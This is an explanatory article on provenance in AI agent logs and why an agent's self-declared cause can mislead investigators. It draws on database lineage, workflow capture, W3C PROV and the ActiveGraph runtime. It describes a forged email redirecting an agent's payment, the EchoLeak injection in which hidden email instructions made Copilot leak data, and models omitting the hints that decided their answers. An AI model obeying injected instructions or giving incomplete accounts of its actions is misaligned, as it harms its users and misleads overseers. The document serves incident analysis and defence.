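# Self-declared causes in AI agent records and how they can mislead investigators

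## What it means for an agent to record the cause of its own action

An AI agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that lets the model take actions, such as searching a mailbox, running a command, editing a file or sending a payment. A person gives the agent a task, and it works through a series of steps with little supervision. It leaves records as it works, and many of them include stated causes. A log entry may link a payment to the request that led to it. In a closing message, the agent may explain that it rewrote a function because a test had failed. Investigators usually turn to these records first when something goes wrong.

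Computer scientists use the word provenance for a record of what a result or action came from: the data, steps and parties that produced it. A group at the W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a similar definition and added that statements about provenance can have a provenance of their own. A person or program makes each statement, and in an agent's records it is often the model whose action needs explaining. When the agent writes that a certain input led to a certain action, the statement is a declared cause. It may well be right, but it appears in the log beside timestamps and account numbers, in the same format, so a reader can easily mistake it for something that someone checked.

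### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle runs in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output. At the start this includes the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The model cannot run anything itself, so the runtime carries out the call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls until the model produces a final answer.

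OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary for logging what agents do, gives completing a financial transaction for a user as an example of agent work. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's instructions include the company's payment policy, which lets it pay an approved invoice once a manager asks. A manager writes that a supplier's invoice is due and should be paid today. The model requests the invoice, and the runtime returns it. The model then requests a mailbox search for anything else from the supplier, and the runtime returns an email saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving the new account. The model requests a payment to the new account, and the runtime sends it.

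Last, the agent writes an entry in the company's payment log. It records the manager's request in the field for the cause and the payment policy in the field for the reason. The email, which was a forgery, appears in neither field. Some days later the supplier asks where its money is.

### Who writes each part of the record

The company can now go back to the transcript and to any logs its other software keeps. The transcript stores the agent's context, reasoning, tool calls and results in sequence. It looks like one document, but its contents come from several sources.

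| Part of the record | Who writes it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer or the company; the runtime inserts them | The payment policy |
| User's message | The user | The manager's request |
| Reasoning text | The model, often with a second model summarizing | Working text before each search and before the payment |
| Tool call | The model | The order to pay the new account |
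| Tool result | The tool; the runtime appends it | The invoice and the forged email |
| Times and identifiers | The runtime | When the payment went out |
| Statement of cause and reason | The model | "Manager's request", "payment policy" |
| Outside log | A separate program that watches the agent | The payment order as it left for the bank |

An observed record comes from something outside the agent that monitors what the agent reads, calls and writes. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which separate programs monitor the agent's tool connection, command line and file system. The runtime's log is close to an observed record because the model does not write it, but a fault in the runtime can corrupt both the agent's work and the log of that work.

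The reasoning text needs the most care, even though it looks like the best evidence of why the agent acted. The company may never have had it. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers who use its Claude models through the programming interface never receive the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. They can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no reasoning text by default. Codex likewise keeps a readable summary next to an encrypted item. Even the raw text would be only the model's own account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, classes a reasoning trace as something the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation behind the output. A model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note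 it never mentions, and in experiments, models have left out the hint that decided their answer.

Even the simpler question of what text the model was given can be hard to answer afterwards. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that when an agent is tested, its instructions come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider, so there may be no one who has all of them. In long runs, Codex also replaces a conversation that exceeds a set length with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. If the invoice agent had found the forged email early in a long run, the email might have reached the payment step only as a phrase in a summary.

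### Four meanings of "caused"

At least four claims could answer the question of what caused the payment. In the invoice case, they refer to different pieces of text.

One kind of cause is the trigger, the event that starts a step. Here it was the manager's request, because without it the agent would have paid nothing that morning. Wang and colleagues identify a trigger by asking whether the step would have happened at all without it, however the agent carried it out. The runtime can sometimes log a trigger directly, as when it is programmed to retry after an error. If the model chose to act on something it had read, somebody has to infer the trigger.

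A much weaker claim is that something was in the context. A good log can establish with little doubt that the request, the policy, the invoice and the email were all there, but this shows only that the runtime supplied the text. Wang and colleagues write that a step may consume ten items and depend on one of them.

If the email changed what the agent did, then the payment would have gone somewhere else had the email been missing or different. Logs record only what happened, so an investigator has to test this by running the agent again with the email altered, or by a comparable method such as tracking how data flows through the system.

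The agent also gives a reason, here the manager's request and the payment policy. Wang and colleagues use "declared" to describe the source of a causal link, which they treat separately from its type, and they rank links that the agent reports about itself as the weakest.

The invoice entry can easily mislead because it contains nothing false. The request did start the payment, and the policy did permit it. But a policy can permit a payment without causing it. Anyone can judge whether the policy justifies the payment by comparing the two, and the answer would be the same if the agent had never had the policy in its context. The entry fairly explains why a payment went out, but the investigator wants to know why it went to that account.

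Software labels can add to the confusion. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents a runtime for agents, uses the term "causal links" for explicit structural connections among the runtime's records, such as the path from a model's output through a tool call to the resulting event. The paper expressly does not claim that the content of one record caused the content of another. Logging these connections is sensible, but someone who sees the word "causal" in an export from the system, without the paper for reference, could read far more into it.

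### Testing a cause

A tested cause is an input that someone has shown to matter by changing it, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the action changes. Write X for the input in question. The comparison is between

P(action | context) and P(action | context with X changed),

where P is the probability that the agent takes the action. If the two differ, X made a difference. The comparison needs probabilities because a model given the same text twice may produce two different outputs, so one altered run that ends differently proves little. The investigator runs the agent many times from the same point, with and without the change, and compares how often the action occurs.

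In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ask anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history to test that explanation. The test is to have the same agent continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect the explanation names. They argue that a person who labels a finished transcript, however carefully, cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it.

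The source is easier to trace in the invoice case. Before the payment, the new account number appears only in the email, so a careful reader would find the source by matching digits. But suppose the forger had also written that the matter was urgent and the usual phone call to the supplier could wait, and the agent had then skipped the call. A skipped call leaves no text to match against the email. The agent could have skipped it because of that sentence, the manager's "today", or a habit the model acquired in training, and the transcript would look the same in all three cases.

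Several choices determine what a test can show, starting with how the investigator describes the action. Without the email, the agent in the example would still pay the invoice, but into the old account. Without the manager's request, it would make no payment. Both inputs are causes: the request caused the payment, and the email determined which account received it. An investigator who defines the action as "paid the invoice" will therefore conclude that the email was not a cause.

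The investigator can also change the input in several ways, such as deleting the email, replacing it with harmless text of the same length, altering only the account number, or attributing the same words to a different sender. Altering the number shows whether the agent copies it, while changing the sender shows whether the message's source affects what the agent does, which is useful to a company deciding how far to trust its mailbox.

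Removing a real cause from the context can leave the agent's action unchanged in two situations. First, if the forger sent the same announcement twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, because the other is enough. Second, the email may already have had an effect outside the context. For example, the agent may have saved the new account in the company's supplier database when it first read the email. An investigator who restores the moment just before the payment and removes the email from the context will then see the agent look up the account in the database and pay the forger again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the general point that editing only the history measures the direct effect of the context, with the state of the world held fixed. To measure the email's total effect, the investigator has to start the second run before the email arrives or also change the database.

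### Blame, repair and prevention

An investigator who trusts the payment log will start with the manager, asking whether the manager really sent the request, whether someone had taken over the manager's account, and whether the policy was too loose. The likely remedies are a second approver for each payment, a stricter policy on who may request one, and a review of other payments this manager requested. These measures are reasonable, but the agent would still take bank details from incoming mail. The forger could write again in the name of another supplier, and the second approver would pass that payment too, because the invoice would be genuine and the amount correct.

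Once the company knows that the email determined which account the agent paid, each part of its response changes. It has to review every payment whose account details came from a message, no matter who requested the payment, and remove the forged account from any database the agent wrote to. To prevent a repeat, it has the agent pay only accounts on a verified list and has a person phone the supplier before the list changes.

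Blame also shifts from the manager to the forger and to whoever connected the agent to the mailbox without such a rule. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm on the actual run minus its probability on a run with the party's relevant decisions removed. Responsibility then depends on both that contribution and what the party could reasonably have foreseen. The manager did contribute, because without the request there would have been no payment to misdirect, so the manager's share of responsibility depends on foresight. A manager who knew nothing of the email could hardly have foreseen where the money would go. Hu and colleagues concede that nobody observes the contribution directly. Investigators have to approximate it, for example by replaying altered runs, and a declared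 cause gives them neither probability.

Something close to the invoice case has happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Through a vulnerability called EchoLeak, an email with hidden instructions could lead the underlying model to give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) could only partly determine the causes from public information. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. These are different faults, and fixing one may not fix the other.

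Ezell and colleagues write that to go further, investigators would need the full activity logs, the reasoning text and the documentation of Copilot's defences. To rerun an incident, they would also need details such as the exact model version and its settings. Much of this does not last. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. But a company may keep a payment log for years, so the agent's own account of the cause can easily outlast everything an investigator would need to test it.

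## Databases and scientific workflows: provenance that is computed, observed or declared

Database researchers were asking where a result came from long before language models could run tools, and they could often answer exactly. A relational database stores data in tables, and users retrieve it with queries written in a language such as SQL. Each operation in a query has a fixed mathematical meaning, so anyone who has the query and the tables can work out which rows produced an answer without anyone having to declare them.

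### Provenance derived from the query

Suppose the company in the invoice case keeps a table of suppliers and a table of unpaid invoices.

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| s | Suppliers | Alder Print, account 4410 |
| i1 | Unpaid invoices | Alder Print, £900 |
| i2 | Unpaid invoices | Alder Print, £350 |

A clerk asks for the name and account of every supplier with an unpaid invoice. The database joins the two tables by pairing each supplier row with every invoice row that has the same name. Row s matches both i1 and i2, so the join produces two rows. The database then keeps only the name and account columns. This makes the two rows identical, so the database merges them into a single answer for Alder Print, account 4410.

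The simplest provenance for this answer is its lineage, the set of all input rows that contributed to it, here {s, i1, i2}. The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) points out that lineage does not show that the answer needs only one of the invoices. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) had already introduced two more precise notions. Why-provenance lists the witnesses for an answer, each a set of input rows that is enough to put the answer in the result. The clerk's answer has the witnesses {s, i1} and {s, i2}. Where-provenance identifies the cells from which the query copied a value. The account number came from row s, so no invoice appears in its where-provenance, even though the query would have returned no answer without one. The manager's request and the forged email differ in much the same way.

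How-provenance also records how the rows combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, label every input row with a variable and calculate with the labels as the query runs. When a join combines two rows, their labels multiply. When several rows merge into one, their labels add. A product therefore stands for rows used together and a sum for alternatives, and the clerk's answer gets the polynomial

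s·i1 + s·i2.

Each term corresponds to a witness. The polynomial can contain more information than the witnesses because it also counts how often the query used a row and in how many ways it reached the answer. The gain over lineage is larger. In an example from Green and colleagues, two answers have the same lineage, rows p and q, but their polynomials are 2p² + pq and 2q² + pq. If p turns out to be unreliable, only the second answer still holds, since q alone is enough to produce it.

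The polynomial also predicts what the query would return if the tables were different. Each variable takes the value 0 if its row is deleted and 1 if the row stays. If i1 is deleted, the clerk's polynomial equals 1·0 + 1·1 = 1 and the answer remains; if s is deleted, it equals 0 and the answer disappears. Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the polynomial always agrees with running the query on the altered tables. For these queries, arithmetic can therefore replace the experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp demand for agents.

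The proof covers queries that select, join and merge rows. It does not cover a query for suppliers with *no* unpaid invoices, where deleting a row can add an answer. Researchers have had to extend the algebra for such cases. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) continues this work with queries that filter groups of rows, for instance by their total. "Monus" is a form of subtraction.

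Even computed provenance can depend on how a query is written. The clerk could have written the query to read the supplier's name from the invoice table instead of the supplier table. Both versions return the same answers on any data, but the where-provenance of the name differs. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan show that the smallest witnesses, however, are the same for equivalent queries.

### When deleting a cause changes nothing

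The answer is overdetermined because either invoice is enough when combined with s. An investigator who removes the clerk's rows one at a time will therefore find that s matters but that neither invoice seems to, even though removing both invoices would also remove the answer. The same problem would arise if the forged announcement were sent twice.

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, handle this with definitions adapted from the philosophy and computer science of causation. A row is a counterfactual cause if deleting it alone removes the answer. It is an actual cause if there is some set of other rows, called a contingency, such that the answer survives the deletion of that set but then disappears when the row goes as well. The responsibility of a row is

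ρ = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency).

Row s is decisive without any other deletions, so its responsibility is 1. Row i1 becomes decisive only after i2 is deleted, so its responsibility is 1/2, and the same is true of i2 once i1 is deleted. With ten unpaid invoices, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. These figures measure how close a row is to being decisive on its own, not its share of the blame, and here they add up to 2.

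The measure is most useful when the lineage is long. Meliou and colleagues imagine a user who has Tim Burton in mind and asks a film database for the genres of films directed by "Burton". The query returns Fantasy and Horror, as expected, but also Music and Musical, whose lineage contains 137 rows. For Musical, four rows share the highest responsibility, 1/3. One is *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical. The other three are the directors Tim, David and Humphrey Burton, so the user can see that the query was ambiguous. *Manon Lescaut*, one of several films by Humphrey Burton, has a responsibility of only 1/5.

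Responsibility also depends on which rows count as possible causes and which as fixed background, a division that Meliou and colleagues leave to the user. If the clerk treats i2 as background, no permitted deletion makes i1 decisive, so i1's responsibility drops from 1/2 to 0 although the data are the same. A report that an input "was not a cause" is therefore incomplete without a list of the inputs the investigator was willing to remove.

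### Disclosed and observed provenance

Much scientific work runs as workflows rather than database queries. A scientific workflow is a series of programs in which each passes its output to the next. Because a program in the series can compute anything, its inputs and outputs may be known while the connection between them is not. Somebody or something therefore has to supply a record, and *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two ways of getting one. With disclosed provenance, users or applications supply the information, and the provenance system only stores and searches it. An agent's declared cause is disclosed provenance. With observed provenance, the system monitors programs and derives the record from what they do.

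Researchers at Harvard built the Provenance-Aware Storage System (PASS) into the Linux operating system. When a program starts, PASS records its command line, its settings and the libraries it loads. It then records each file the program reads. When the program writes a file, PASS attaches all of this information to that file. The record doesn't depend on programs reporting what they did or on users remembering to make entries.

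PASS records low-level operations rather than the experiment as a scientist would describe it, so its observed provenance carries less meaning than a good disclosed record. Observed records also take up space and can reveal more than anyone intended. Braun and colleagues describe a manager who writes an employee's review using comments from coworkers. If the file carries its observed provenance, the employee can find out who commented. A manager who had to enter the sources by hand would be very unlikely to reveal them by mistake.

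Disclosure restricts people to tools that support it and relies on the information those people or tools have. GenePattern, a platform for biomedical analysis, records which analysis turned which data into which result, but it may lack information about which version of a mathematics library did the arithmetic. It also cannot detect when a researcher "fixes" an input file outside the platform, so the same analysis gives a different result on what looks like the same input. Braun and colleagues wanted to run GenePattern on top of PASS so that each system could supply information the other lacked.

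Version control has long combined computed and declared provenance. The software compares files to find which lines of code changed, and the programmer writes a message explaining why. The software cannot check that explanation. Entries in an agent's log often combine computed and declared information in the same way.

Angelino, Braun and colleagues (2011), in *Provenance Integration Requires Reconciliation*, later tried to integrate PASS with StarFlow, a Python environment for data analysis. StarFlow saves time by rerunning only what a change affects. Users declare which files each analysis reads and creates. StarFlow adds what it can extract from the code, then monitors file reads and writes to check the declarations.

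Their example program reads a file, dat.in, and writes its result to dat.out. Depending on what it finds in dat.in, it calls one of two slow analysis functions, pca or cluster, both of which use an outside library called stats. The source file also contains a function, compare, that the program never calls. The systems respond differently to later changes:

| Change | StarFlow | PASS | Did the change affect what produced dat.out? |
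|---|---|---|---|
| New version of stats | Leaves dat.out as current | Calls for a rerun | Yes |
| Edit to compare | Leaves dat.out as current | Calls for a rerun | No |
| Edit to the analysis function that did not run | Calls for a rerun | Calls for a rerun | No |

The new library version causes the dangerous error. StarFlow does not track outside libraries, so a user who relies on it will take a stale result for a current one. Checking every entry in StarFlow's record would not expose the problem, because the entries are all true and the library dependency is missing. PASS catches the change because it recorded the program opening the library file. But PASS tracks only files, so it treats an edit to an unused function as a change to everything the source file produced, which wastes some computing time.

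The attempt to connect the systems revealed another mismatch. StarFlow can list the dependencies of dat.out from the code alone, before the program runs, but it then has to include both analyses. Angelino and colleagues point out that such a list is a prediction, whereas provenance records what happened. They had to create a new kind of link, "stands-for", to connect the planned file to the one a particular run produced. An agent's written plan is likewise a prediction until something outside the model confirms that the step took place.

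What an observer records also depends on where it is placed. Coe, Doty and colleagues (2014), in *Provenance Capture Disparities Highlighted through Datasets*, produced several records of the same kind of office task, in which university librarians compile a report on 20 peer institutions. One method modified the web browser and the document-sharing system. It missed every email because nobody had modified the mail program. The other method monitored the whole desktop. It captured the emails but had trouble showing that text had passed from one application to another. In the invoice case, the first method would have missed the forged email, and the second would have recorded the email and the payment but no link between them.

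### Dependency explosion

An observer that cannot see inside a program has to treat each output as if it may depend on everything the program has read. If a program reads a hundred files and writes one, PASS lists a hundred ancestors. Braun and colleagues call the unwarranted links "false provenance". The problem grows with time, because a program that stays open for days keeps adding inputs. Security researchers who trace break-ins through system logs call this dependency explosion, or dependence explosion.

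*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) uses a staged attack to measure how many possible causes an audit log can leave open. A user spends 29 minutes reading 14 emails and visiting 11 websites. The user clicks a malicious link in one of the emails, and the browser downloads a program that opens a back door into the computer. An administrator later finds the program and tries to trace its origin through the system's audit log. The log shows that the browser created the file, but also that any of 225 network connections could have supplied it. Tracing the attack through the mail program is similarly inconclusive, because that program had opened all the emails.

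Timing does not show which connection led to the file write. The browser queues file writes and handles them later, so the connection closest in time to the write was to Google. Between the visit to the malicious page and the write, 21 harmless connections were active.

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy called BEEP, which relies on how such programs are built. A browser or mail program spends most of its running time in a loop, and each pass through the loop handles one event, such as a message or a page request. All 94 long-running programs the researchers examined had this structure. BEEP finds the loops in the compiled program, logs where each pass begins and ends, and tracks the memory used to transfer work between passes. This reduced the dependency graph for the attack from 354 links to 23, and the graph still led back to the malicious email. An earlier method, which split the program's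 history at each network read, reduced the graph to 145 links but lost the path to the email. Over three staged attacks, BEEP's graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from the ordinary audit log.

BEEP needs changes to each program it tracks. In *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar instead use ordinary audit logs, which they prune using assumptions about how attacks unfold. One assumption is that if suspicious input subverts a harmless program, it does so soon after the program reads it. Their system, MORSE, therefore gradually reduces the level of suspicion it assigns to a well-behaved program. In tests on data from exercises in which hired attackers broke into computers, this and a related technique made the graphs of attacker activity 35 times smaller without losing any significant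 step. The assumption fits a browser with a security flaw better than it would fit a language-model agent, which may still have an instruction in its context hundreds of steps after reading it.

Sometimes an investigator has no log, only two snapshots of a system and the rules that govern it. In *Observed vs. Possible Provenance*, Blount, Chapman and colleagues (2021) examine what can be recovered in that case. Their example is the board game Connect Four, in which players drop coloured discs into a grid, played on a board of three columns and three rows. Given the rules, the empty board and the full board at the end, their program finds 27 sequences of moves that could have led from one to the other, including the game that was played. Any position that appears in all 27 sequences must have occurred, and a single recorded position from the middle of the game eliminates many of the alternatives.

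Blount and colleagues call the result "possible provenance". It could help decide which moments in a process are most worth recording. The method works only if the process follows its rules, so they think it may be unsuited to detecting intruders, who often get in by breaking rules. In the invoice case, it could list routes by which the new account number might have reached the payment, but only if the investigator already knew every route available to the agent.

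### What a PROV statement asserts

Records from different systems are easier to combine in a common format, and W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the best-known one. It describes entities, such as a file or a painting, and activities that use and generate entities. It also has "agents", a term that covers any person, organization or program with some responsibility for what happened. Three statements about the invoice case might read:

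- used(payment step, email)
- wasGeneratedBy(payment order, payment step)
- wasDerivedFrom(payment order, email)

A program that watches the agent could supply the "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" statements. "wasDerivedFrom" is the stronger claim that the email affected the payment order in some way. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint and generated the picture, but one would not normally say that the picture derives from that paint. The standard sets no test for derivation and treats it as "determined by unspecified means". The statement is therefore its writer's claim, and it is valid in the format whether it comes from a controlled experiment or a guess.

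The people who developed PROV's predecessor, the Open Provenance Model, had learned this from a mistake. Their first version included a rule that if a process used one thing and generated another, the second derived from the first. *WasDerivedFrom Cannot be Inferred* (Moreau, 2009) showed that the rule fails on timing alone, since a process can generate its output before it uses the input in question. If an agent sent a payment and then opened an email, for example, the rule would wrongly infer that the payment derived from the email. Seven members of the group voted on the point, and all agreed. One of them, Simon Miles, remarked that firmer definitions of use and generation would require knowledge of a process's internals that the recorder may not have. In later W3C discussions, Miles still wanted people to be free to assert a real effect between two things where they saw one.

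In *Provenance Traces*, Cheney, Acar and Ahmed (2008) complained that most models of provenance relied on informal ideas such as "influences" or "depends on" without making clear what they meant. PROV's concept of derivation is still informal in this way, which may be unavoidable in a format meant for paintings and cars as well as data.

Software can check a PROV record, but mainly for coherence. W3C's *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* defines a valid record as one that presents a consistent history. The invoice agent could write wasDerivedFrom(payment order, payment policy), and the statement would pass because the policy existed before the payment. Software can miss inconsistencies too. Klyne (2012) reminded the working group that someone who has only the record, and cannot assume it is complete, may find some violations but never know whether others remain.

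PROV can record who made a set of statements by grouping them in a "bundle", which can have provenance of its own. A company could use one bundle for what its runtime logged and another for what the model wrote. If an export merges the two, a later reader cannot tell which statements came from the model, because they all use the same notation.

### Why a language model breaks the guarantee

Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar, in *A survey on provenance*, order types of provenance by how much information the recorder can use. The most detailed type, which traces individual pieces of data, normally requires operations with clearly defined meanings, like those of a query language. In a workflow, the steps can be arbitrary functions, but the connections between them are known. Below workflows are processes whose internals are generally unknown, so the recorder has only their inputs, outputs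 and settings.

For provenance, a call to a language model belongs with the processes whose internals are unknown, even for an engineer who can inspect every number in the calculation. A join has a matching condition that keeps other suppliers' invoices out of the clerk's answer, but a typical language model has no such condition. It computes each next piece of text from the whole context, and although some parts affect the output heavily and others hardly at all, no rule in the program separates them. A strict lineage for the invoice agent's payment would therefore contain the manager's request, the policy, the invoice, the email, the list of tools and everything else the runtime had supplied.

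Agents also have no known short formula like s·i1 + s·i2, in which an investigator could set the email to zero and read off the result. The investigator has to run the agent repeatedly instead, and overdetermination increases the number of runs because items may need to be tested in combination. Ten items in the context have 1,024 possible subsets. The clerk's database can evaluate a polynomial for all of them in an instant, but an agent would need a batch of runs for each subset the investigator wants to try.

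BEEP's remedy is also hard to apply to agents. An agent runs in a loop with clear boundaries between passes, but on each pass the runtime gives the model the text accumulated from earlier passes. Splitting the run at those boundaries therefore does not separate the email from the other inputs.

The guarantee fails only at the model's own steps. When an agent queries a database, the provenance of the returned rows is as sound as it would be if a person had run the query. The runtime can record that it added those rows to the model's context, and software that intercepts tool calls can record what the model then requested. Neither can determine which of the rows, if any, led to the request. Where an agent's event log has a field for that information, the model often fills it in.

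## ActiveGraph: an event log in which events name their cause

Every event in ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime for agents, has a `caused_by` field, which the model does not fill in. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes the system and includes excerpts from a real log, so readers can work out where each causal statement came from.

ActiveGraph treats the log as the primary data, whereas in most agents it is a by-product of the work. Software can add events to the log but never change them, and the runtime computes the agent's current state by applying the events in order. That state is a graph of objects, such as companies and claims, with labelled relations between them. The work is done by pieces of code called behaviours, each of which the runtime starts when a certain kind of change to the graph occurs. A behaviour may query a model, call a tool or create objects. All of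 this enters the log as new events, which can start further behaviours.

### The published log

The demonstration run performs due diligence on three companies, making the checks an investor makes before buying into a company. It produces 671 events, which yield 93 objects and 76 relations, and it makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The objects include 24 research questions, 25 claims, 25 items of evidence, one contradiction and three memos. The package comes with stored answers, so none of the model calls reaches a live model. Anyone who runs it gets the same log, byte for byte, in under 30 seconds. The run therefore shows how the log is structured, but it gives no evidence of how a live model uses what it reads.

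These are some of the first events:

| Event | What happened | caused_by |
|---|---|---|
| evt_002 | The user set the goal "Diligence: Northwind Robotics" | empty |
| evt_003 | The behaviour company_planner started | evt_002 |
| evt_004 | company_planner created an object for the company | evt_002 |
| evt_005 | company_planner finished | evt_002 |
| evt_007 | The behaviour question_generator sent a request to the model | evt_004 |

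Each object also has a provenance block, which records the behaviour that created the object and the event that started that behaviour. For a claim, such as "Northwind Q3 revenue grew 28% YoY to $42M", the block also records the model request that produced it. Separate relations link the claim to a research question, to its source document (under the label "derived_from") and to the supporting evidence.

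### Who writes the links

Active Graph, the package's public description, includes a short program that helps show which information a behaviour supplies and which the runtime adds. When a behaviour in the program creates an object, it passes the object's type and contents but no cause, so the runtime must add the caused_by pointer and the provenance block. The runtime can do this reliably because it started the behaviour and has a record of the event that triggered it.

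For relations, by contrast, the behaviour's code specifies the two objects and the label, which is "depends_on" in the sample program. The programmer chose that label, as well as "derived_from" and the link from evidence to claim. If the behaviour uses a model, the model's answer may also determine which objects the code connects. A behaviour that gives the model a single document can record the source without asking the model. If it gives the model several passages and asks which of them led to each claim, it stores a declared cause. Nakajima does not specify which method the diligence package uses, and the resulting relation would look the same either way. Like a derivation statement in W3C PROV, the relation includes no test of whether it is correct.

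The sample program also has a behaviour called "researcher". When an open research task appears, it creates the claim "Market early but growing." with a confidence of 0.7. It looks nothing up, because both the sentence and the number are fixed in the code. This is only a toy example of how the functions work, but its log would record a complete and accurate origin for the claim: the researcher behaviour created it in response to a new task. The Active Graph page says that "Bad behaviors produce bad graphs" and claims only to make the badness inspectable. It is inspectable here because anyone who opens the code will find the fixed sentence, but if a model had written the claim, the code would contain no such line.

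### What caused_by points to

Nakajima defines caused_by as a pointer to the event that triggered the current one. In the published log, the start of the company_planner behaviour, the object it created and its completion all point to the user's goal. They would point there even if the behaviour had created an object for the wrong company. The pointer explains why the behaviour ran when it did, but not why it produced that content.

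A behaviour can also use more than its trigger, because the runtime gives it a view of the graph. Some behaviours wait for a pattern, such as a claim that addresses an unanswered question. That pattern needs a claim, a question, a relation between them and the absence of an answer, but the single event that completes it becomes the trigger. Similarly, the contradiction in the demonstration run depends on two claims, but if the second one to arrive sets off the check, the pointer leads only to that one.

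Suppose the invoice agent ran on ActiveGraph, with a payment behaviour that starts when a manager asks for a payment. The caused_by chain would lead from the payment to the manager's request, and the forged email would be somewhere in the view of the graph. An investigator would get the same answer that the model gave in the payment log, but it would come from the runtime and would certainly be correct about the trigger. Moving the job from the model to the runtime removes the risk of a false entry, but the entry still doesn't explain the account number.

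### Replaying a run from stored answers

ActiveGraph can rebuild a run from its log without contacting a model. In its strict mode, replay works as follows:

1. A behaviour starts again and assembles its request to the model.
2. The runtime computes a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes.
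3. The runtime looks in the log for a response stored under that hash and hands it to the behaviour.
4. The behaviour carries on and emits its events. The runtime compares each one with the original and reports an error at the first difference.

A successful replay proves that the same log gives the same state. Behaviours must not read the clock, draw random numbers or fetch data by routes the runtime cannot record, but nothing stops a programmer from breaking these rules. Strict replay can also expose violations, because the behaviour's events will differ the second time.

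However, replay does not show that a named cause mattered. In the invoice case, the runtime would assemble the request with the email in it, find the stored answer and record a payment to the forger's account, whether the email had decided the account or the model had ignored it. If the investigator deletes the email first, the hash changes, the log has no answer to the new request, and strict replay stops with an error. That error only confirms that the email was part of the request, since deleting a comma from the payment policy would cause one too.

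Determinism in ActiveGraph applies only to a log that already exists. Nakajima writes that it is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible", but he also calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", which could suggest that the agent would do the same thing again.

Syed and Silaghi (2026) measured this in another runtime, *Pollard*, using a detector for outside calls, and found none in 155 strict replays. A replay of this kind succeeds if it makes no calls to the model. They add that success cannot prove the original service was correct.

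Pollard also guards against reusing a stored answer at the wrong point in the history by identifying each step by both its input and its parent step. When Syed and Silaghi used a cache that matched tool calls by their arguments alone, it reused results from the wrong history 930 times. ActiveGraph stores tool responses by tool name and arguments, and Nakajima does not explain how replay would distinguish identical calls with different results, such as lookups of a supplier's account before and after a change.

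### What a fork with a changed input would add

ActiveGraph can also fork a run, which an investigator could use to begin to test a cause. The runtime copies the events up to a chosen point, rebuilds the state from stored answers and continues live with the investigator's changes. In a 200-step run with a change at step 150, the first 149 steps require no new model calls. A comparison tool lists the objects and relations that differ between the two runs.

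For the invoice agent, the investigator would fork the run just before the model chose the account and replace the email with harmless text. The model would then have to respond to a new request. If it still chose the same account, the investigator would have evidence that the email did not cause the choice, which replay alone could not provide.

One fork is still weak evidence because some of the differences it shows may be due to chance, although Nakajima writes that the comparison shows what differs "as a consequence of the change". The investigator again needs repeated runs with and without the email. The forks that keep the email must also query the model anew, since the runtime could otherwise recognize their unchanged requests and return the same stored answer every time. The payment tool needs a harmless substitute, or a live fork could send real money. The paper describes forking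 as a feature but reports no experiment of this kind.

### "Total" provenance and its uses

In a table comparing agent designs, Nakajima rates ActiveGraph's provenance as "total" for the question of why something is in the context, and rates systems that add a separate memory to an agent as "partial". The "total" rating is fair, at least for work that goes through the runtime, because an investigator can trace any object to the behaviour and event that put it there. The paper's abstract goes further and says the example's "full causal structure" can be recovered from the log alone. That is true of the chain of triggers, but the log doesn't record which items in a request to the model changed its answer, even when every item's history is complete.

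Even so, investigators can use a complete record of requests to rule out causes. In an ordinary agent loop, almost anything the agent has read could be a cause. In ActiveGraph, each behaviour assembles its own request, and the log keeps it. If the forged email is missing from the request that produced the payment order, it cannot have influenced that answer directly. It may still have had an effect through an earlier step, but the investigator can check that step's request in the same way. In a run with 103 model calls, this could save a lot of testing. A fork also depends on such a record, because it needs a state that the runtime can restore.

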